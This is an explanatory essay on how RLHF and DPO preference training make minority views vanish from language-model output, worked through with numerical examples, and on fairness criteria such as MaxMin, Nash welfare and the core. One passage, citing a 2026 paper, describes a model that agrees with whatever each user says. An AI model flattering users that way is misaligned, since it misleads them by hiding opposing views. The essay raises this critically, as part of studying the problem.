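# Correcting the underrepresentation of minority perspectives in aligned language models

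## How preference training loses minority views

A language model produces text piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which is called pretraining, and then tune it so that its answers suit its users. Much of this tuning relies on annotators, people paid or asked to judge model answers for training. They compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Annotators often disagree, but the usual methods pool their choices into a single score for each answer and train the model to produce high-scoring answers. In the process, a minority perspective, meaning a view or preference held by only a small share of a stated population, can disappear from the model's output.

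Nobody has to intend this. Most of the effect is arithmetic, and two answers and two groups of people are enough to show it.

### The training pipeline

The standard procedure for preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was applied to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. InstructGPT is old, but it is a convenient example because the paper gives the counts.

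In the first, supervised step of training, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. All later steps start from the resulting model.

Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The supervised model had generated most of these answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers used these comparisons, called preference data, to train a second network, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for the kind of answer the contractors tended to choose.

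Reinforcement learning came last. The model generates answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Pushed too far, this goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people like and some bad answers score well by accident. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence compares how probable an answer is under the tuned model and under the starting model, takes the logarithm of that ratio, and averages it over the tuned model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. Training then maximizes

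average reward − beta × KL divergence from the starting model

where beta sets the strength of the penalty. With a small beta the reward dominates. (Readers who compare papers should check the convention: Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, use beta for the inverse of this quantity, so that their large beta is a weak penalty.)

### One reward model averages the groups

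Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns two scores into a probability of choice. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of answers A and B, then

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Rearranged, this gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)). P depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding five to every score leaves it unchanged.

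Suppose A won a fraction p of its comparisons with B, and let q be the reward model's predicted probability that A wins. Fitting the model means choosing the q that makes the data most likely, which is the q that minimizes −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Setting the derivative to zero gives q = p. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, the gap between the two scores therefore implies a probability equal to A's share of the choices.

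When the annotators belong to different groups, that share is an average. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write it out:

p = sum over groups of (group's share of the data) × (group's probability of choosing A)

Each group's weight here is its share of the data, so a group that makes up 10% of users but supplies 2% of the comparisons has a weight of 2%. A pooled reward is a reward model fitted to everyone's judgments together, and a group reward is one fitted to a single group's judgments.

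Averaging annotators' choices hides whether disagreement comes from a consistent minority or from individual inconsistency. If 90% of annotators always choose A and 10% always choose B, the pooled rate of choosing A is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. A population in which everyone chooses A nine times in ten has the same rate, and hence the same pooled reward. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), developers who apply the Bradley-Terry formula to a random annotator assume that each answer has a utility and that the randomness in the labels comes from annotators' personal biases, which follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve). Two groups that never agree do not fit this assumption, but the fitting procedure still produces a reward from their labels.

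Preference training also loses strength of feeling. Suppose 90% of the data comes from a group whose members lean slightly toward A and choose it 60% of the time, and 10% comes from a group whose members detest A and choose it 1% of the time. The pooled share is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.541, so A gets the higher score. If we instead fit a separate reward to each group, the gap in A's favor is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 for the large group and ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.595 for the small one. The average weighted by share is −0.095, which favors B. Reading these gaps as strength of feeling is a contestable Bradley-Terry assumption, but the problem is not limited to that model. As Halpern and colleagues explain, two populations can produce identical choice shares and still differ in which answer benefits them more on average, unless choice probability rises linearly with the difference in benefit.

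### Ninety against ten

The reward model favors the majority's preference, but the minority's 10% share is still visible in the finite reward gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. The larger loss comes in the next step.

The penalized objective has an exact solution. The tuned model's probability for an answer is proportional to

(starting model's probability) × exp(reward / beta)

Suppose there are two answers, the starting model gives each equal probability, and q is the probability of A after tuning. Training maximizes q × gap − beta × [q ln 2q + (1 − q) ln 2(1 − q)], which peaks where ln(q / (1 − q)) = gap / beta. With a gap of ln 9, the odds on A are therefore 9 raised to the power 1/beta.

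At beta 1, the odds of the tuned model giving the majority's answer rather than B are 9 to 1, so it gives the majority's answer 90% of the time, in proportion to its support among annotators. At beta 0.5, the odds are 81 to 1, or 98.8%. At beta 0.1, they are 9 to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion to one, so users will practically never see B, even though one annotator in ten preferred it.

| Beta | 90% against 10% | 60% against 40% | 51% against 49% |
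|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 51.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 69.2% | 52.0% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9999% | 98.3% | 59.9% |
| 0.01 | effectively 100% | effectively 100% | 98.2% |

*How often the tuned model gives the majority's answer, starting from even odds.*

The bottom rows are the realistic ones. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which proves the two-answer result in general form, gives the usual range of beta as 0.01 to 0.1. Those values raise each side's support to between the 10th and the 100th power. The formula implies that an answer needs 61.3% support to take 99% of the output at beta 0.1, and a little over 51% at beta 0.01.

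When annotators split 51–49, the reward gap is only ln(51/49), or 0.04. At beta 0.1 this has a modest effect, and the answers split about 60 to 40. At beta 0.01 the 49% side keeps less than 2% of the answers, and if two annotators in a hundred change their minds, the two sides trade places. Without the penalty, the answer with the higher reward is given every time, however small its lead. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the same 51–49 split to illustrate this in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, and call the disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to the instability as much as to the unfairness, because an arbitrarily small shift in opinion can swing the output from all of one answer to all of the other.

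When a question has several options, the less popular ones can together have the support of nearly half the population and still almost disappear from a model's answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey question on the best way to reduce income inequality, with four policies supported by 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people. If a Bradley-Terry reward fits those preferences and the starting model gives each policy equal probability, then after training with a beta of 0.1, the three less popular policies together appear in about one of every 23,000 answers.

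Real starting models are rarely neutral, and their bias can help or hurt minority views. If the starting model in the 90–10 example gives the minority's answer a 90% probability, this head start exactly cancels the majority's advantage at beta 1, and the tuned model splits evenly. At beta 0.1, the odds against the minority's answer are still about 390 million to one. An answer to which the starting model gives almost no probability may remain very unlikely after tuning, even when annotators like it. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the starting model's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, far more lopsided than the reward model's. They suspect that answer length is the cause, since the probability of a text shrinks with every added word.

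All these figures describe the target of training, which actual runs may not reach. Stopping early weakens the effect but cannot remove it because, as Xiao and colleagues argue, the target itself is skewed even when the reward model captures human preferences perfectly.

Some sharpening is also useful. If nine annotators in ten mark the correct sum and the tenth makes a mistake, a model that gives the wrong sum 10% of the time helps nobody. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of preference data, and note that much of it is probably random error, in which case favoring the majority reduces noise. Their own experiments worked best somewhere between the standard setting and full proportionality. But reward modeling treats mistakes and sincere minority views alike, averaging both in as votes for the less popular response.

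### Direct preference optimization

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO rearranges the exact solution above to express the reward in terms of the tuned model. Up to a constant for each prompt, the reward equals beta × ln(tuned probability / starting probability). Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the language model's own probabilities, so developers can minimize it directly on the preference data, without reinforcement learning. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the KL penalty remains implicit in the comparison with the starting model. For minority views, the theoretical optimum is therefore the same as under RLHF. In the 90–10 example, DPO fits beta × ln(odds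 on A) to ln 9, which again gives odds of 9 to the power 1/beta. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) warns that the implied reward is poorly calibrated wherever the starting model gives an answer very little probability, which is especially relevant to rare views.

### Three places where a view can disappear

The worked example assumed that the annotators included the minority, that they could choose either answer, and that developers did nothing to the votes except pool them. Each assumption can fail, so a view can disappear through the choice of annotators, the choice of candidate responses (the answers annotators choose between), or the way developers combine the judgments.

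Preference training can rely on a narrow pool of annotators. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, partly based on how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. Some of this screening is sensible quality control, but it also filters out people who disagree with the researchers. Of the 19 contractors who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and none was 65 or older. The researchers acknowledge that the group does not represent everyone the models will affect. Even a random sample of 40 people would have a 45% chance of missing a view held by 2% of the population (0.98 to the 40th power).

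There is some evidence against such a loss. When the researchers trained reward models on four fifths of their contractors, the models predicted the remaining fifth's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, only slightly below the 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. Other contractors who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as the original ones did. But all these people came through the same hiring firms, so the results provide little evidence about views missing from the whole pool. And because a single contractor labeled most comparisons, the data rarely show where a second person would have chosen differently.

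Recruiting more annotators with minority views cannot correct the data if none of the candidate responses expresses those views, because a comparison records only a preference among the responses shown. If every response takes the majority's side, an annotator from the minority can only pick the least bad one, and that choice is recorded as an endorsement. The candidates usually come from the model being trained, so they tend to resemble one another, which is a problem for the design of feedback collection. Halpern and colleagues also review a proof that adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the others, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

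Many developers combine judgments in a way that loses more information than averaging. According to Halpern and colleagues, several prominent projects collect multiple labels for each comparison and keep only the majority vote. In the 90–10 example, this changes 0.9 to 1 before reward model training begins, so the minority's judgments are lost at every value of beta.

Pooling also behaves in unexpected ways when there are more than two answers. Halpern and colleagues show that an unconstrained Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method that scores each option by how often it beats a randomly drawn rival. This rewards broad acceptability. Suppose 45% of annotators rank three answers A, C, B; another 45% rank them B, C, A; and the last 10% rank them C, A, B. Answer C beats each rival in 55% of comparisons, A beats B in 55%, and the fitted rewards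 come out about 0.13 apart, with C on top. At beta 0.1, from a neutral start, the tuned model gives C about 75% of the time, A 20% and B 5%. The favorite of one annotator in ten has won, and the favorite of 45% has almost vanished. So having few supporters is not always what sinks a view. Strong opposition can do it as well, and a mild compromise that few people would have chosen first can benefit. (Some sets of preferences run in a circle, with no overall winner, which makes any single ranking partly arbitrary.)

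Real reward models are less flexible than this analysis assumes, because one set of parameters has to score every answer to every prompt. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that a linear reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agreed on which was better. The most common kinds of comparison have the most influence on the fit. If the model can get a unanimous preference wrong for this reason, it can also get a minority preference wrong when that preference appears in only a few prompts.

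### Small groups, badly served groups and minority opinions

A model can serve a larger minority worse than the smallest one. Take three groups with 60%, 35% and 5% of the data, whose members choose A over B with probability 0.90, 0.20 and 0.85. The pooled probability is 0.54 + 0.07 + 0.0425 = 0.6525, which differs from the largest group's probability by 25 percentage points, the middle group's by 45, and the smallest group's by 20. At beta 0.1, the tuned model gives A 99.8% of the time. This suits the 5% group, which mostly agrees with the 60% group, but members of the 35% group reject A four times in five.

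Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the mismatch between the pooled reward and a group's own reward. The bound grows with the distance between that group's preferences and those of each other group, weighted by the other group's share. The mismatch therefore depends on how different a group's preferences are as well as on its size, since a small group has little influence on the average. As a result, the worst-served group, the one whose preferences the model satisfies least, may be quite large. In this example, a method such as MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-served group, would favor the 35% and could leave the 5% worse off than before.

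A demographic minority differs from a minority defined by its opinions. People who share an ethnicity, age bracket or nationality may disagree about an answer much as the rest of the population does, and people who share an unusual opinion may have nothing else in common. Chakraborty and colleagues use the example of movie reviews, where the majority cares about positive sentiment and the minority wants short answers. Kim and colleagues define groups only by which answer people rank first. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, mean demographic groups when they suggest giving more weight to annotators from a minority if the text affects that minority most.

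Minorities defined by demographics and minorities defined by a shared opinion can both matter, but they call for different data. Recruiting annotators to match a census brings in a rare opinion only to the extent that the opinion correlates with census categories. A report should also state which population it means, since a view held by 5% of a country's adults may be the usual view in one of its regions. Checking the wrong kind of group can miss the loss entirely. If one annotator in ten wants short answers, and these annotators are equally common among men and women and in every nationality, then comparing average satisfaction by sex or nationality will show no difference even after the model has stopped giving short answers.

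## Choosing the groups and the fairness criterion

A model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors optimizes what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". To replace that rule with one it has chosen deliberately, a developer has to decide which population the model should represent, how to divide that population into groups, and on which questions the model should reflect disagreements between groups, because every fairness criterion depends on these decisions.

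### The reference population

A developer could align a model with the preferences of its annotators, its users, the citizens of a country, or everyone it affects. Annotators are the easiest to study, but developers hire them to stand in for other people, so their opinions matter mainly as evidence of what those people think. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start with everyone the system will affect and ask how to consult them. A developer could draw a representative sample, convene a citizens' assembly, or let people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children may need someone to speak for them because their preferences are hard to collect.

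"Everyone affected" can mean almost anyone. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) narrow it to groups with a material stake in the system's decision, through their welfare, rights, institutional role, expertise or accountability. For a tool that screens job applications, that includes the applicants, even though they never prompt it. For a tool that drafts private letters, nearly everyone with such a stake is a user. A tax authority's chatbot should probably be accountable to citizens.

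### Drawing the groups

Developers can group people by demographics, by stated opinion, or by clusters that an algorithm finds in their judgments. With demographic groups, a census gives the sizes and outsiders can check the result, but the groups can miss a minority defined by its opinions. Grouping by stated opinion finds that minority, but only on the questions people were asked. A person in the minority on car-free streets may side with the majority on school uniforms.

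Clustering can reveal a group that nobody thought to name, such as people who want short answers. But Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, that a cluster can predict choices well without corresponding to a stable value or a real community. They recommend checking that the cluster reappears when the data are resampled, that it predicts choices on new questions, and that it predicts better than simple descriptors or a few earlier answers do.

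Groups that are too coarse can hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani construct an example in which two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, but a model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. The model gets the overall rate of 50% right but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

Dividing people into groups that are too small also produces errors. If 20 groups are each satisfied with 70% of a model's answers, and each supplies 25 judgments, the lowest observed satisfaction rate will average about 53% by chance alone. A developer who trains for the group with the lowest rate would then be fitting the model to sampling noise.

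### Questions on which representation is owed

Pluralism applies to questions with several reasonable answers and no established correct one, so a model need not represent anyone's opinion when it gives the boiling point of water. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines an answer as correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. Developers may exclude some answers on other grounds, such as safety.

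Both definitions appeal to popularity, which is a problem for small minorities. If 2% of a population rejects a medical procedure on religious grounds, nobody has verified that they are wrong, but they are too few to count as a significant swath. A popularity threshold would exclude their view before any fairness criterion was applied. It seems better to ask first whether evidence could settle the disagreement, and to let popularity affect how much space a view receives but not whether it is eligible.

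Bao and colleagues suggest finding questions where values differ by looking for low agreement between groups and for preferences that vary by subgroup. These signals also pick up factual mistakes that are more common in one group than another, so someone still has to read the questions. Where the groups agree, the model should show that agreement, because inventing a difference would produce a stereotype.

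### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways for a model to represent several views. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents all the reasonable answers, in one response or a set of them. Under steerable pluralism, it faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a stated population would.

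Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their hypothetical population, 50% want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access. An Overton response presents all three positions. A steerable model instructed to prioritize access for people with limited mobility bases its answer on that priority. A distributional model gives arguments for current access in 20% of conversations.

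Overton pluralism suits advice and public controversies, where readers benefit from seeing the alternatives and there is room for a long answer. Its main danger is false balance, in which a weakly supported view looks equal to a strongly supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, though they note that models were poor at this at the time.

Steerable pluralism works well for writing assistance and other uses where people know what perspective they want. It does little for people who never ask for one, and a broad label such as "rural voter" can produce a caricature.

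Distributional pluralism is the natural choice for simulating a survey, and it also works for answers too short to list alternatives. It is less suitable for personal advice, because each user sees only one draw from the distribution. The model would also express a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, unless the developer first restricts the answers to reasonable ones. And a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to match.

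Evidence for the three kinds of pluralism is uneven. By mid-October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani had found 29 works that tied one of these kinds to a measured human population. None tested Overton pluralism for a particular country or subgroup, so claims that a model covers "all reasonable views" are based on views collected from populations as a whole.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object that a model can satisfy such definitions in aggregate while failing in every individual conversation. Suppose 80% of users favor one policy and 20% another, and the model agrees with whatever each user says. Its answers match the population exactly, but no user sees the opposing view. The paper's test is small and covers two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, but the objection does not depend on it. A developer can respond by also checking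 the model's answers to users who have already stated an opinion.

### One example, several criteria

Suppose 80% of a population belongs to one group and 20% to another, and a model can give three answers. The larger group values answer A at 10, B at 7 and C at 0. The smaller group values A at 0, B at 6 and C at 10. B is a compromise that both groups find tolerable. The model may vary its answer, so its policy is a set of probabilities, and the policy's value to a group is the average of that group's values for the three answers, weighted by those probabilities. This example omits the KL penalty to keep the arithmetic simple.

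If the model knew which group each user belonged to, it could give A to one group and C to the other, and everyone would get 10. The groups conflict only when they must share a policy, which happens when the model cannot tell users apart, when an answer affects people other than the user, or when telling users what they already believe is the problem.

The utilitarian average weights each group's value by its share of the population. A scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, B scores 6.8 and C scores 2, so maximizing the average always means choosing A, which has a value of 0 for the minority. A pooled reward also ranks A first, because 80% of people prefer it to either alternative.

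The MaxMin objective depends only on the group with the lowest value. B alone gives the majority 7 and the minority 6. Mixing in a little C raises the minority's value and lowers the majority's, so the lowest value is highest when the two are equal. If the model gives B with probability p and C otherwise, the majority gets 7p and the minority gets 10 − 4p. These are equal at p = 10/11, where both groups get 6.36.

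Nash welfare is the product of the groups' values, each raised to the power of that group's population share. A value of zero for any group makes the product zero, so maximizing it never leaves a group with zero if some option gives every group a positive value. *Fair mixing* (2017) describes the rule as a compromise between the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. If the model gives A with probability a and B otherwise, the majority gets 7 + 3a and the minority gets 6 − 6a. The weighted product peaks at a = 1/3, where the majority gets 8 and the minority gets 4.

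All three criteria belong to one family, which Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) use in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. With population weights, its members maximize

(sum over groups of share × value^α)^(1/α)

for some α no greater than 1. The average is α = 1, Nash welfare is the limiting case at α = 0, and the result approaches MaxMin as α falls without bound. Lower values of α give more priority to whichever group is doing worse.

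| Criterion | A | B | C | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 1) | 100% | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| α = 0.5 | 63% | 37% | 0 | 8.89 | 2.22 |
| Nash welfare (α = 0) | 33% | 67% | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| α = −1 | 13% | 87% | 0 | 7.39 | 5.22 |
| α = −5 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| MaxMin | 0 | 91% | 9% | 6.36 | 6.36 |
| Each group picks its favorite, in proportion to its size | 80% | 0 | 20% | 8 | 2 |

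*How often the model gives each answer under each criterion, and what the groups get.*

The last row is a simple form of proportionality, similar to proportional alignment, in which the majority's favorite appears 80% of the time and the minority's 20%. Under Nash welfare, the minority gets 4 instead of 2, while the majority gets the same in both cases. The minority gains because Nash welfare uses the compromise, which is neither group's first choice.

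If the model has to give the same answer every time, Nash welfare and MaxMin both pick B. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) uses Nash welfare when the output may vary and MaxMin when a group needs one consensus statement.

### The effect of group weights

The choice of population now affects the answers. For minority shares up to 30%, Nash welfare gives A with probability 1 − (10/3) × the minority's share. If the minority makes up 20% of the people affected, A appears a third of the time. If a developer instead uses the annotators as the population, and only 5% of them belong to the minority, A appears 83% of the time. The average switches from A to B once the minority exceeds a third. MaxMin does not depend on group size, so a group of ten people counts as much as a group of ten million.

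Some developers give every group equal weight, as Zhong and colleagues do while noting that this is a normative choice. With equal weights, B wins even on the average score, by 6.5 to 5. But the result then depends on how many groups the developer draws, even when no one's preferences change. If the majority is split into two groups with identical preferences, A and B tie at 6.67. If it is split into three, A wins by 7.5 to 6.75. Weighting groups by population avoids this problem.

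People who favor maximizing the average can also protect a minority by giving its members more weight. In the example, the average favors B once each minority member counts slightly more than twice as much as a majority member. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for a related problem, deciding whose judgments to collect on a limited budget. Maximizing an unweighted average can leave a group arbitrarily badly served even when the budget could meet every group's minimum requirement. But whenever the requirements can all be met together, some set of group weights makes a plan that maximizes the weighted average meet them. The paper's method gives extra weight to groups that matter especially to an application and separately prioritizes whoever is currently badly served, since these may be different people.

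The strongest argument for the average is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 and that *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to RLHF. Suppose that each person's preferences over lotteries, and society's, follow the standard axioms of expected utility. Suppose also that society's preferences treat people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Then society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities.

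The disputed premise is that society should follow the expected-utility axioms. Under those axioms, a lottery can never be better than its best possible outcome. Yet Nash welfare ranks a mixture of one-third A and two-thirds B above either answer alone, scoring the mixture 6.96, B 6.79 and A zero. Anyone who thinks that taking turns can be fairer than always giving the same answer has a reason to reject the premise. If only the quality of each individual answer matters, the theorem remains convincing.

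### The core

Welfare functions produce a single number for society. The core, a concept from cooperative game theory, asks instead whether any set of people has a legitimate complaint. It gives each coalition control over a share of the probability equal to its share of the population. By Blair and Larson's definition, a coalition can block a policy if some alternative satisfies

(coalition's share of the population) × (value of the alternative) ≥ (value of the current policy)

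for every member, and the left side is strictly larger for at least one of them. A policy that no coalition can block is in the core.

The minority can block the policy of always giving A, because putting its 20% share of the probability on C gives its members 0.2 × 10 = 2, while always giving A gives them 0. The majority can block MaxMin, because putting its 80% share on A gives its members 8, while MaxMin gives them only 6.36. It can block always giving B for the same reason. Everyone together can block the policy of letting each group pick its favorite, because moving to the Nash policy benefits the minority and leaves the majority no worse off.

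No coalition can block the Nash policy. We can show this by dividing what each group would get from an alternative by what it gets under the Nash policy, then averaging these ratios by population share. The average is 0.8 × 10/8 + 0.2 × 0/4 = 1 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C, so no mixture of them exceeds 1. A blocking coalition with population share s would need a ratio of at least 1/s for every member and more for at least one, which would push the average above s × 1/s = 1. The same proof works for Nash welfare in general. In a small simulation of text generation, Blair and Larson found that no coalition could block the Nash policy, but coalitions could block both random output and the policy with the highest total value.

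The core usually contains more than one option. Here it contains every mixture of A and B in which A appears between one third and two thirds of the time. When A appears one third of the time, the majority gets 8 and the minority gets 4. When A appears two thirds of the time, the majority gets 9 and the minority gets 2. Nash welfare happens to select the first of these mixtures, which is the best one in the core for the minority.

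These calculations assume that people care only about how much they value the answers. Under the Nash policy, the minority's favorite answer, C, never appears. A minority that wants its own view voiced, rather than a tolerable compromise, may prefer the policy in the last row of the table. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) formalizes this concern by defining a core in terms of each person's share in the decision, and proves that a policy that maximizes ordinary Nash welfare can fall outside it. If a group's share in the decision is the probability of its favorite answer, maximizing Nash welfare over those shares gives A 80% of the time and C 20%. Developers therefore have to decide whether fairness to the minority means giving it answers it values or making sure its favorite answer sometimes appears.

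For Overton pluralism, the relevant version of the core applies to a set of views instead of a lottery. In an example adapted from *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2025), six people each approve of some views from a list of five, and an answer has room for three. Four of the six people are entitled to two of the three places. They can object if, for some pair of views, each of the four approves of more views in the pair than in the whole answer. With lotteries, a policy in the core always exists. Whether a set of views in the core always exists was still an open question in December 2025, although a recent proof covers answers with up to eight places.

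### What comparisons cannot reveal

The example stated what each answer was worth to each group. In practice, developers have to estimate those values from comparisons, which determine a Bradley-Terry score only up to an added constant, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes. Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, each group's reward has a separate unknown constant for every prompt.

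Suppose the minority's estimated rewards for the three answers are 10, 16 and 20 instead of 0, 6 and 10. Every predicted comparison stays the same. But A now gives both groups an estimated reward of 10, so neither appears badly served, and MaxMin picks A every time. Nash welfare also switches to A. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own method, where a constant that cancels out of every comparison can still change which policy is chosen. Their guarantees hold only for the constant they fix in advance.

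Adding the same constant to both groups' scores also changes the result. Researchers sometimes add such an offset because Nash welfare needs positive values. An offset of 5 raises the probability of A from one third to two thirds, and an offset of 10 raises it to 1, leaving the minority with nothing.

Adding a constant to a group's scores doesn't change which answer has the highest average, since it raises every answer's score equally, but multiplying the scores can. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that doubling one person's rewards leaves that person's preferences unchanged but may change which policy has the highest total. In the example, more than doubling the minority's scores gives B the highest average, which is the same as giving each minority member more than twice the weight. Bradley-Terry data supply a scale of sorts, but a group of decisive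 annotators gets larger gaps between its scores than a hesitant group that cares just as much.

| Criterion | Adding a constant to one group's scores | Multiplying one group's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average | no effect | can change the policy |
| MaxMin | can change the policy | can change the policy |
| Nash welfare | can change the policy | no effect |
| Core, as defined above | can change the policy | no effect |

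There are several replies to this objection, and each has a drawback. The simplest is to normalize. Alamdari and colleagues describe rescaling each person's values so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The A/B/C example already follows this convention, apart from a factor of ten, which is why its numbers look comparable. But the convention makes the result depend on the worst answer available. Suppose there is also an answer D, which the majority values at 0 and the minority at −10 on its original scale. After rescaling, the minority's value for A is halfway up its range, and Nash welfare picks A every time. The minority then loses everything it had gained, even if the model would never give answer D. A developer who normalizes should therefore fix the list of reference answers beforehand and restrict it to plausible ones.

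*Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024) builds a similar convention into the core. Its version, core fair share, requires a coalition's objection to succeed even if the rest of the probability goes to the worst possible use. Added constants and changes of scale then cancel out of the comparison. But the worst possible use depends on the available answers, so D would again weaken the minority's claim.

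Another reply is to avoid comparing how strongly different groups value policies and use only how each person ranks them. Under the proportional veto core, which Alamdari and colleagues adapt to policies, a coalition of 60% of people can block a policy if all its members prefer more than 40% of the possible policies to that one. Applied to all mixtures of A, B and C, this rule permits mixtures of A and B in which A appears between about 18% and 42% of the time. The Nash policy falls within that range, and rescaling either group's values would not change the range. Alamdari and colleagues favor a related rule, quantile fairness, which tries to give everyone a policy that is high in their own ranking. Both rules use proportions of the possible policies, so they too depend on which answers are on the list.

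A developer can also replace reward with a quantity that has natural units. A group's win rate, or the accuracy with which a reward model predicts its choices, runs from 0 to 100%, with no unknown constant. Ding and colleagues do this by measuring how accurately the training labels represent each person. These frequencies can be compared across groups, but they measure how often a model is right about people, not how much its errors matter to them. They are often sufficient for detecting neglect. Whoever decides how much one group should give up for another has to make a moral judgment about the stakes and should state it openly.

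### Equality by making everyone worse off

Equal treatment, perhaps the most obvious criterion, does not require good results. Equal reward requires every group to get the same value from the model's answers, and equal accuracy requires the reward model to predict every group's choices equally well. A model that gives A half the time and C half the time provides both groups with 5, while always giving B provides 7 and 6, which is unequal but better for everyone. Philosophers call this problem with equality the levelling-down objection.

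Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, train models for several groups and monitor a fairness index that has this problem. For each question, they divide the standard deviation of the groups' rewards by the mean reward, square the result, add 1, and take the reciprocal. They then average over questions. The index equals 1 whenever all groups receive the same reward, however low, so the coin toss between A and C scores 1, while B scores 0.994.

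The index can also be close to its maximum when rewards are noticeably unequal. Srewa and colleagues stop giving extra weight to badly served groups once the index reaches 0.99. Two groups with rewards of 0.55 and 0.45 meet that threshold, even though one gets 22% more than the other.

Equal accuracy is also a flawed criterion because some groups are harder to predict than others. If 90% of one group's members choose the same answer in each pair, but only 65% of another's do, a model that ignores individual differences can be at most 90% accurate for the first group and 65% for the second. Equalizing the two accuracies would require predicting the first group badly on purpose. A more sensible criterion compares each group's accuracy with the highest accuracy possible for that group.

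Supporters of fairness criteria can reply that the objection applies to equality, not to priority for the badly served. Lowering every group's value never improves the MaxMin score, since it lowers the minimum too. But MaxMin ranks values of 6 and 6 equal to values of 9 and 6, because the minimum is the same, so it needs a tie-break in favor of the better outcome. Nash welfare doesn't need one as long as all values are positive, because any group's gain increases the product. The core also excludes waste, since the whole population counts as a coalition and can block any policy that could be improved without making anyone worse off.

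A developer who still wants equality can first discard every policy that has an alternative at least as good for all groups and better for at least one. Economists call switching to such an alternative a Pareto improvement. In the example, this step removes the coin toss between A and C, because B is better for both groups. The most equal of the remaining policies is also the MaxMin policy, which gives each group 6.36.

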